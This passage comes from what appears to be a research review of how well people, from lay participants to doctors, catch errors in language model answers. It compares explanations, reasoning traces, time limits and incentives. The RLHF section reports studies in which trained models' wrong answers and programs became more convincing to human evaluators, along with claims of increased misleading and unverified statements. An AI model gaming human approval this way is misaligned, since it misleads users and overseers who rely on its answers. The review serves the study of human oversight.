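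Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A participant who confirmed one true detail in GPT-4's argument may have taken that as support for the conclusion.

Participants answered 74% of the questions correctly, or 73% when GPT-4 had also suggested what to look up. GPT-4 was right on 75%, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer. Ten people who researched the questions without help from a model also averaged 73%.

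The difficulty of the questions may explain part of the contrast with the search links in the Theta experiment. Anyone can check the percentage of water in the lungs on a page that states it, but a beginner who reads a web page about contract law still has to work out how the rule applies to the case, with GPT-4's interpretation already in mind.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Kim and colleagues used twelve wrong explanations, three of which contradicted themselves. One of the three included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants detected 30.3% of the errors when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it was consistent.

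Even so, about 70% accepted an answer whose explanation contradicted it. Detection was only slightly higher than the roughly 27% for wrong answers that had no explanation, whether or not they included links. The contradictions appear to have mainly cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect. This comparison was not randomised either, since the contradictions occurred only in answers to three questions, which may have been easier.

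*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* gives a better test, because its researchers placed contradictions in both right and wrong answers. In August 2025, they used the same twelve questions with 604 US adults, none of whom used language models more than about twice a week. Every model answer came with an explanation and no links. Participants chose the right answer 24.6% of the time when the model was wrong and 67.2% of the time when it was right.

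Contradictions reduced agreement with the model from 85% to 62%, but participants answered 45% of the questions correctly whether or not the model contradicted itself. They noticed that something was wrong, but they agreed less often with right answers as well as wrong ones. Before the task, three quarters of them had watched a video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos did not significantly change agreement overall, although participants who saw the machine version agreed with contradictory answers somewhat less often, at 57%.

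The two experiments differ in what readers could infer from a contradiction. In the Theta experiment, contradictions occurred only in wrong answers, so anyone who noticed one and switched sides was right to do so. When contradictions are equally common in right and wrong answers, noticing one doesn't help readers tell which answer is correct. They know that at least one statement is false, but they still have to work out which. For the population figures for Brazil, they can do this with simple arithmetic. In another case, the planted contradiction was that Jamaica had banned diving at the sunken city of Port Royal and that licensed companies ran tours there, which gives readers little basis for deciding which statement is false.

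Contradictions have helped people catch errors by earlier models. When participants in the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues rejected a wrong explanation, 41% of the reasons they gave were based on a contradiction. For example, GPT-3.5 called a claim about the American judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave details of his death and burial that confirmed it. Among people who also had the passages, 16% of the reasons were based on a contradiction and 63.5% on the passages.

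Looking for contradictions works only when the model's mistakes are easy to see. Recchia and colleagues warn that this would not work against a model whose errors are consistent with each other, or one that deceives people competently. Training on human approval may also make wrong answers more convincing, so better writing does not necessarily make errors easier to find.

### Reasoning traces and supporting arguments

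Some models write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Research reviewed by Palod and colleagues suggests that traces do not reliably reflect how a model reached its answer, and that a trace can be wrong when the answer is right. A trace may therefore be no better a basis for judging an answer than a justification written afterwards.

For their experiment with exam problems, Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 25 high school graduates to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either the full trace from DeepSeek R1, a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. DeepSeek V3, a separate model, wrote the arguments afterwards.

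Half of the answers were wrong, so accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of correct answers that people accepted, which the paper calls recall. This gives

detection rate = 2 × accuracy − recall

The paper also reports directly how many wrong answers people accepted. The two sets of figures differ slightly.

| Shown with the answer | Detection rate, reported directly | Detection rate, from accuracy and recall | False alarm rate | Sensitivity, d′ |
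|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.8% | 46.7% | 39.6% | 0.16 |
| Supporting argument | 42.0% | 41.6% | 26.0% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning trace | 46.0% | 44.8% | 25.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 49.0% | 47.8% | 34.0% | 0.39 |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 53.1% | 32.3% | 0.54 |

The false alarm rates come from the same part of the paper as the directly reported detection rates, and d′ is calculated from these two columns.

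In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants who saw the reasoning trace judged 60.4% of all answers correctly, the same share as those who saw arguments for and against the answer. The two-sided arguments did produce the highest detection rate, and the supporting argument alone lowered detection by about 4 or 5 points. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and supporting arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

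The trace left detection almost unchanged and made people accept more correct answers. Every type of explanation improved d′, which measures how well people distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest among participants who saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues suggest that these participants knew too little to judge an answer without one.

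The sample is too small to rank the formats. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the margin of error for the difference between two groups is about 14 percentage points, even before accounting for repeated judgments by the same person. The largest difference in detection, between the supporting and the two-sided arguments, was 11 points. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons.

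Still, the supporting argument had much the same effect here as the explanation in the Theta experiment. In both cases, the text reduced false alarms (correct answers judged to be wrong) by 11 to 14 points and detection of wrong answers by 4 or 5. This suggests that whether an explanation is true has some influence on whether people accept it, although neither text made wrong answers easier to detect.

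### Arguments on both sides

If an argument for the model's answer makes readers more likely to accept it, adding an argument against it might offset that effect. The fact-checking experiment provides the clearest evidence that this helps in some cases and hurts in others. When GPT-3.5's ordinary verdict on a claim was wrong, people who read arguments for both sides were right 56% of the time, compared with 35% for those who read the ordinary explanation. When the verdict was right, they did worse, at 73% compared with 87%. Both differences were statistically significant.

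Readers of the two-sided version did not see the model's preferred verdict, and their 56% accuracy was close to the 54% people reached with passages and the 49% with no help. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from removing a misleading verdict rather than from the arguments. If the differences between the two formats stayed the same, readers would be more accurate overall with two-sided arguments only when the model was wrong more than about 40% of the time.

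The two texts were often hard to choose between. One false claim said that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. GPT-3.5's supporting text repeated the claim, while its opposing text said he ranked fifth. A reader who did not already know Torre's rank could not tell from the texts alone whether the claim was true.

In 42% of their written reasons, participants said they had chosen the stronger argument. In another 27%, both texts supported the same conclusion, sometimes because GPT-3.5 had failed to argue for the side it was given. Such a failure can be useful because it suggests that one side was harder to defend, but readers would not get this evidence from a model that argues equally well for either side.

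In a separate experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested two-sided arguments in a setting closer to ordinary use. 192 people from Prolific each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban after talking to GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's initial answer was wrong for exactly one of the four. Half the participants first read model-written arguments for both possible answers.

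Participants who read both arguments did not improve significantly more after the conversation than those who did not. They answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% for the others, and neither group did better than the 75% they would have reached by accepting the model's initial answers. But when the initial answer was wrong, participants who had read both arguments did better than the others, and they did not do comparably worse when it was right.

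These results are compatible. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, a gain of 10 points on those answers raises overall accuracy by 2.5 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. In the Palod experiment, where half of the answers were wrong, the same gain would have raised it by 5 points.

However, the evidence for a benefit is weaker than the evidence for no overall effect, because Recchia and colleagues had not planned the analysis of wrong answers in advance. The conversation also makes the result harder to interpret, because participants could sometimes succeed by believing the model. They got the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's initial answer was wrong, but in 20 of those 72, GPT-3.5 had supported the correct answer during the conversation. In most of the others, participants drew out contradictions or combined information from several questions.

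Participants who had read both arguments also generally moved less towards the model's initial answer. This caution helps when the model is wrong, but people can be cautious without understanding the subject better. Their stated probabilities were less accurate overall, probably because the other group had more confidence in a model that was usually right.

### Reasoning and lists of alternatives in radiology

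Specialists have more knowledge to check an explanation against. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. Some worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis. The researchers left the output unedited, so the errors were GPT-4's own.

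Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, 7.2 points higher than those who saw a single diagnosis, and 9.7 points higher than those who saw a list of diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's errors.

The figures for wrong diagnoses do not show that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists more than seeing a single diagnosis. Radiologists followed 30% of wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning and between 25% and 31% when they saw a single diagnosis, depending on whether the accompanying text was also wrong. The detection rate was therefore about 70% or slightly higher in both groups.

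Part of the higher accuracy came from GPT-4 itself, which was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. Radiologists were also somewhat more likely to follow a correct diagnosis when they saw the reasoning. They followed it about as often when the explanation contained an error as when it did not (94% and 91%), which suggests they did not rely on a close check of the steps.

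Further analyses by Spitzer and colleagues give mixed results. Step-by-step explanations kept their advantage over a single diagnosis after a statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But there was no significant advantage in the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. That comparison is fairer because the radiologists saw the same cases with equally good advice, but it uses less of the data. GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, and its errors in the other formats were not always in the same cases.

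The list of five diagnoses had a much clearer effect on detection. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options made the list look complete, so radiologists stopped considering other possibilities, which a doctor's own list of possible diagnoses is meant to prevent.

A ranked list justifies several diagnoses but may not give a reason to doubt the top one, as an argument against that answer would. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses more than twice as often with the lists as with step-by-step explanations. Length does not seem to explain the difference, since the lists averaged 209 words and the explanations 189.

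### When explanations expose errors

People are poor at judging an explanation from its text alone. In the Theta experiment, participants used a seven-point scale to rate how well each response justified its answer. Explanations without links averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. With links added, the averages were 5.99 and 5.44, so participants could distinguish the two at least slightly.

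In the Palod experiment, participants found 83% of the supporting arguments helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although a different model had written those arguments afterwards. They found only 56.5% of the actual reasoning traces helpful in this way. Participants judged answers less accurately when they found a trace helpful. In those cases they accepted 87% of the answers and were right in 56% of their judgments, compared with 36% and 67% when they did not find the trace helpful.

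An explanation is therefore most likely to expose an error when the error leaves a visible flaw in the text, such as population figures that do not add up, or when the reader can check the text against a relevant source, a scan or prior knowledge. Otherwise, a fluent explanation mostly makes readers more willing to accept the answer.

Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o to justify both right and wrong answers, and nine of its twelve explanations for wrong answers contained no contradiction. If a model can defend either answer equally well, readers can't use the quality of the defence to judge which answer is right.

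## Checking under time limits, rewards and feedback

Checking an answer takes time and effort, so people may catch fewer errors when they are in a hurry or when a mistake has no consequences for them. Many experiments set a time limit, but measuring its effect requires comparing people given different amounts of time. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell why someone quickly accepted a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues note that people who accept a plausible answer with little checking may simply be managing their time.

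### Three minutes to judge an answer

Wen and colleagues gave all their evaluators the same time limits, so their experiment measures how well people detect errors under time pressure but not how much that pressure affects them. They hired 35 native English speakers who freelanced through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. The evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was correct, after seeing the model's choice and its argument. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which most people need at least 15 minutes to read.

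Another ten evaluators, all computer science or electronic engineering students, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Everyone practised first, and accurate judgments earned $3 instead of $1.50 for a question and up to $9 for a program.

The purpose was to find out whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder to catch. It could do so in four steps:

1. People rate a model's answers, and some wrong answers win approval because they look right.
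2. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these ratings. It learns to give high scores to whatever the raters liked, including features that made wrong answers look right.
3. The original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.
4. Scores can rise because more answers are correct or because the wrong ones are more convincing. If correctness is hard to improve, the adjustments mostly favour convincing answers.

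A little arithmetic shows how strong the incentive can be. If p is the share of answers that are correct, then

approval rate = p × (share of correct answers approved) + (1 − p) × miss rate

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and people approve 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is then 60%. If the wrong answers become more convincing and people approve 65% of them, the overall rate rises to 72.5%, even though the model is no more accurate. If people still approved only 40% of wrong answers, the model would have to get about 81% of its answers right to reach the same rate.

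Wen and colleagues tried three sources of reward. Two were reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on the general ratings that visitors to the website Chatbot Arena give to chatbots. The third, for the programs, was a reward for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on about two simple tests of their own. The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

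| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, after RLHF | All judgments mistaken, before | All judgments mistaken, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

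Correctness barely improved, while overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. For the questions, the share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 53–59% to 30–35%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. For programs, it fell from 70% to 52%. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correctness instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less often, which supports their explanation.

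The wrong outputs also changed after RLHF. Before it, an argument might start in favor of one option and end in favor of the other. The later arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found their invented evidence more convincing. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after RLHF they could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. They were also harder to read, so evaluators depended more on their tests.

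Less effort does not explain the drop. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions for both versions of the model, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540 before). Since they ran out of time on the questions, a longer limit might well have helped, but no group had one.

### Doubts about the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that it cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, so the model rarely had enough text to answer the question. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed. The reward models were never given the passage. Training could therefore hardly raise p in the formula, and the main way left to gain approval was to raise the miss rate.

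Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the three set-ups, which used general chatbot ratings. This time they supplied the full passages and used Llama 3.1, a newer model that can process longer texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. When they shortened the passages again but kept Llama 3.1, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, but other changes also affected the result.

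The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that withholding the passage from the reward model followed earlier work, in which human judges had not seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids for checking an argument, and that the published paper does not mention the restriction. They found a milder problem in the programming task, where about 30% of problem descriptions were too long for the model's input limit. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code that is hard to read.

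The evaluators still approved about two thirds of the trained models' wrong answers, which were real outputs that they had three minutes to judge. But this criticism gives good reason to doubt that ordinary chatbot training raises the miss rate by 18 to 24 points. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the experiment, so we don't know how convincing people would have found their model's remaining errors. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

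The original models had about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which was small even then. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) looked at the same mechanism a year later. It reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating from evaluators, a 48% increase. In a test about marketplace products, the responses also contained more unverified claims, vague wording, empty rhetoric and statements that were true but misleading. This supports the idea that training can raise approval while making answers less honest, but the paper did not measure how often people detect errors.

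### Reasoning puzzles with and without a time limit

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, varied the time limit. In their three preregistered experiments, a total of 1,372 people answered seven puzzles that have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Participants can work out the answers to such puzzles but cannot work out whether most factual claims are true, so the results may not carry over to factual errors.

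Participants could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o, which had planted errors. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Giving a different answer after consulting the assistant (an override) counts here as a detection if the assistant was wrong and a false alarm if it was right. The d′ values are calculated from the pooled percentages.

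| Experiment and group | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: no time limit | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.62 |
| Study 2: no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.19 |
| Study 2: 30 seconds per puzzle | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.14 |
| Study 3: no rewards or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 |
| Study 3: rewards and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 |

Study 1 took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, 238 of whom had the assistant. Those with the assistant consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles and followed 79.8% of the wrong answers they received. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption "cognitive surrender". However, people without the assistant got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many who followed a wrong answer would probably have made a mistake anyway.

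Accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, whether or not they consulted it. They were also more confident in their answers overall (77% compared with 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly as the assistant gave more wrong answers. People followed wrong answers more often if they trusted AI more, and less often if they scored higher on a short intelligence test.

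In Study 2, 228 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had no limit. Everyone had the assistant for all but one puzzle. People with the time limit did not follow wrong answers more often than people without it (72.3% against 74.6%). A small harmful effect is still possible, because with roughly 750 wrong answers in total, the margin of error on this difference is about 6 percentage points, and somewhat more after accounting for repeated answers by the same person.

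Time pressure had a larger effect on whether people followed right answers than wrong ones. People followed 80.3% of right answers without the limit and 67.4% with it, though the difference between the effects on right and wrong answers was not statistically significant. Some people who appeared to reject an answer may have run out of time. Shaw and Nave counted an expired timer as an incorrect answer. If they also counted it as not following the assistant, this would have inflated both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, and could have hidden a real drop in detection.

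The time limit made people worse at the puzzles. On the one puzzle without the assistant, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who consulted the assistant at least twice, accuracy on puzzles where it was set to give wrong answers fell from 20.4% to 12.1%. People in a hurry may therefore be less able to replace a wrong answer with a correct one, even if they reject wrong answers as often as others do.

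### Fake reviews, tumour cells and a council decision

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found more evidence that haste does harm. They asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants first judged each review alone, then saw the verdict of a simple AI text classifier and could change their minds. Half the verdicts shown were wrong. One group saw only the verdict, one also saw highlighted words that had influenced it, and one saw an explanation by ChatGPT, which could justify either verdict on the same review.

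Haduong and Smith had each participant judge some reviews under time pressure, with a $0.50 bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. Without the time limit, every correct answer earned the same bonus. They measured how often people who were right at first kept their judgment when the AI was wrong, which is a detection rate that excludes people who were wrong at first. Among those who saw ChatGPT's explanations, time pressure significantly lowered this rate.

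In the timed reviews, people in the ChatGPT group also accepted significantly fewer of the AI's corrections when they had been wrong. One participant wrote, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it," but deference alone would have led people to accept more corrections. In the puzzle experiment, people also made less use of right answers under a time limit. Haste may therefore make people less selective about advice as well as more willing to follow it.

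Participants rushed even though the limit left them time to spare, taking an average of 20 seconds under time pressure and 30 seconds without it. The task was also hard. People judging such reviews without help are right only about 55% of the time, so they have little knowledge to help them reject a wrong verdict. The effect might be different for errors they could recognise.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) found that specialists relied modestly more on an AI's advice under time pressure. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images with help from an image-analysis program. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the program's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their reliance averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with a ten-second timer. This is weak evidence about how people detect errors in text, because the scale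 measures movement towards all advice, good or bad, and the program was not a language model.

How people spend their extra time also matters in longer tasks. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 participants wrote an essay on whether a city council should accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. They had seven documents to read and either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a GPT-4o chatbot throughout, some only in the first or last third of the time, and some not at all.

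The researchers planted no errors and found no misrepresentations of the documents when they tested the chatbot, so the experiment has no detection rate. It did measure how well participants knew the documents, knowledge they would need to notice a false statement about them. At the end, participants judged whether eight statements about the facts were right or wrong.

| Access to the chatbot | Statements judged correctly, 10 minutes | Statements judged correctly, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, of 7, 10 minutes | Documents recalled, of 7, 30 minutes |
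|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third only | 51.1% | 54.6% | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 50.3% | 59.4% | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third only | 52.7% | 55.4% | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| None | 50.0% | 57.9% | 2.11 | 2.99 |

Tripling the time improved judgments of the statements by only 3 to 9 points, and when people got access to the chatbot made no significant difference. Recall improved substantially among people who started without the chatbot, but hardly at all among those who had it from the start. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout were worse at judging which documents were trustworthy than people without it (34% correct compared with 44%).

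Essay scores followed a different pattern. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who had it only at the end. With 30 minutes, those who started without it tended to write better ones. A chatbot can help someone in a hurry write a better essay, even if it doesn't improve their knowledge of the sources.

### How much haste lowers detection

The evidence that time pressure lowers detection is weak and does not support a reliable estimate of the size of the effect. The puzzle experiment provides the clearest comparison, with detection rates of 25% without a time limit and 28% with one. The fake-review experiment found a significant drop, but only among people who had first judged correctly, and the drop was clearest in the group with generated explanations. Both experiments are compatible with a drop of a few percentage points, but a drop of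 20 points would be hard to reconcile with the puzzle results unless expired timers hid much of it.

Neither experiment tested a time limit like the one Wen's evaluators faced, which was too short for them to read the source. Such a limit could have a much larger effect because it prevents people from checking at all, whereas 30 seconds may be enough for a short puzzle or a review of about 100 words. But more time does not guarantee better checking, as the long online searches in Recchia and colleagues' experiment showed.

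### Paying people to be right and telling them when they are wrong

Rewards and feedback together had a much clearer effect than time limits. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 238 of the 450 Prolific participants received $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They overrode 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right answers. General suspicion of the assistant cannot explain this, since it would also have made them follow fewer of the right answers.

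Part of the improvement came from better puzzle-solving. When participants had no assistant, their accuracy was 64.2% with rewards and feedback and 42.4% without them. Feedback may also have taught participants that the assistant was often wrong and that the obvious answer was usually wrong. Shaw and Nave always combined rewards with feedback, so their experiment cannot separate their effects.

In an article by Wharton Executive Education (2026), Nave describes a good AI system as one that "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong". Rewards and feedback did not prevent this harm. People who received them solved 45.5% of the puzzles for which the assistant was set to be wrong, 19 percentage points fewer than they solved without it. The gap was 12 points in the control group. The difference between the two gaps could be due to chance, but there is no sign that rewards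 and feedback reduced the harm relative to what people could do alone.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides some evidence on the effect of financial incentives alone. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The AI advice was almost always wrong by design. In three of the experiments, some participants earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and received nothing for declining.

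| Participants with access to AI advice | Correct, no stakes | Correct, with stakes | Declined, no stakes | Declined, with stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, advice on request | 10% | 17% | 1% | 2% |
| Study 3, advice on request, stakes repeated before each question | 11% | 16% | 2% | 8% |
| Study 4, advice shown automatically | 7% | 14% | 1% | 7% |

In Study 4, everyone with AI access saw advice on every question, so participants who answered correctly or declined to answer had not adopted the advice. The combined share of these responses rose from about 8% to about 20%. The detection rate may have been somewhat higher, because some people may have rejected the advice and then given a different wrong answer. In Studies 2 and 3, part of the gain came from participants asking for advice less often. The average number of requests fell from 5.44 to 4.93 in Study 2 and from 5.27 to 4.53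 in Study 3.

Money made people more careful, but most still gave wrong answers. In Study 4, only 7% of people with stakes and AI advice declined to answer, compared with 39% of those with stakes but no advice. Participants who did not remember a detail of the film, such as the colour of a uniform, could not work it out by thinking harder, so they could protect themselves only by doubting the advice or declining to answer. Because the advice was almost always wrong, the experiments cannot show whether stakes would also have made people reject good advice. The researchers used Step 3.5 Flash and chose questions it would get wrong. Newer models they tried, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly.

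Penalties for mistakes do not always help people detect errors. Haduong and Smith paid participants $0.50 for each correct judgment and, for some reviews, deducted $0.80 for each mistake. With the penalty, participants spent 40% longer on their first judgment and 10% longer considering the AI's verdict. But when the AI was wrong, those whose first judgment was right kept it less often, by about 6% without an explanation and 8% with one from ChatGPT. Wen's evaluators also earned more for accurate judgments, but still approved most of the wrong answers that the model gave to questions after RLHF. Extra effort seems to help most when people can solve the problem themselves, as with the puzzles.

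Outside experiments, people also rarely get immediate feedback and may learn only much later that an answer was wrong. *RLHS* (2025) describes a study in a marketplace setting in which participants rated their satisfaction with a model trained on immediate human approval. Their satisfaction dropped significantly once they learned how their decisions had turned out. The researchers propose showing people a simulated outcome before collecting their ratings, so that a model cannot earn a high score with advice that only looks good at first.

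## Professionals reviewing model text in their own field

Most participants in the experiments with trivia, exam problems and hotel reviews knew too little about the subject to recognise a wrong answer. Doctors and programmers who review model text at work know much more, and organisations often treat their approval as the last check before anyone uses it. The radiologists tested by Spitzer and colleagues rejected about 70% of GPT-4's wrong single diagnoses. In simulations of other professional tasks, detection rates range from about a third to about nine tenths.

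### Doctors editing replies to patients

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help doctors answer messages from patients. In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors correct replies drafted by AI. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with draft replies. They could edit each draft before "sending" it.

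Four of the drafts contained significant errors. One misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not address urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 missed the error in each faulty draft, according to a summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service. On average, physicians detected about 33% of the errors. One physician corrected all four drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply with an error. About 15% of all the replies the physicians sent contained one of the four errors.

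For each faulty draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent it without any edits. At least four others must have edited the draft without adequately correcting the error, so failing to review the text explains only some of the misses. An insufficient correction counted as a miss, so some of the physicians who edited the draft may have noticed a problem. Physicians may therefore have noticed somewhat more than a third of the errors.

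Afterwards, 95% of the physicians nevertheless called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted them, 80% said the drafts reduced their mental workload, and 75% considered them safe to use. Only one physician had caught every error, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had just missed one or more. The 70% who called the drafts accurate had some reason to, since 14 of the 18 had no significant error. But a mostly accurate set of drafts isn't safe if a family reads in one of them that a medical emergency is a stomach bug.

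The physicians had to edit the drafts, not judge whether each one contained an error, so a detection rate of a third does not show that doctors are barely better at recognising medical errors than ordinary readers are at recognising altered facts. A physician asked directly whether the child might have ketoacidosis could well have said yes. The physicians also had only 80 chances in total to catch an error, so the margin of error is at least 10 percentage points either way.

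### Errors of omission

A draft reply that gives general advice about stomach viruses may contain no false statements, so checking it sentence by sentence would not reveal the error. To find it, the physician has to reread the patient's message, work out what the symptoms suggest and notice that the reply does not mention it.

Biro's results do not show that such omissions are harder to catch than false statements. Fifteen physicians missed the ketoacidosis, and 13 to 15 missed each of the other errors, including the misspelled medication, which takes no diagnostic reasoning to spot. A difference of one or two physicians is too small to rank the errors by difficulty.

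Research on medical images provides clearer evidence that an omission by AI can mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Readers found a median of 39% of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, compared with 71% when they worked without AI. The system was not a language model, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with many AI errors, so the size of the effect may not apply to drafted text or routine screening.

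### Physicians with training in AI

Professionals might catch more errors if they knew how language models fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

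In a study run between June and August 2025, physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional sources. Half of the physicians had access to unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

| | Unmodified recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
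|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The lower scores show that the planted errors hurt physicians' performance, but they don't measure how often physicians detected the errors. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians could earn points in each case for naming three plausible diagnoses, citing findings for and against them, choosing a leading diagnosis and proposing next steps. The leading diagnosis was worth at most two points. A physician could therefore adopt the model's wrong diagnosis and still earn points for sensible alternatives and tests, or reject it and lose points for a thin justification.

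The scores also average over all six cases, and both groups received unmodified recommendations for three of them. If the physicians who faced planted errors matched the control group's 90.5% on those three cases, they must have got about 62% of leading diagnoses right on the three with errors to average 76.1% overall.

Even that 62% would not be a detection rate, because many physicians never read the errors. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. If the physicians who did not consult it got 80% of the affected cases right, those who did would have got about 54% right. Some who consulted it would have made a wrong diagnosis anyway, but how many is unknown because the trial had no group working without the model.

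Physicians in the trial still followed some wrong advice after 20 hours of training. As Sánchez points out, every participant had received the training, so the trial cannot show whether it reduced the number of errors they followed.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested accuracy cues with 72 AI-trained physicians. They diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour based on the average judgement of three other language models.

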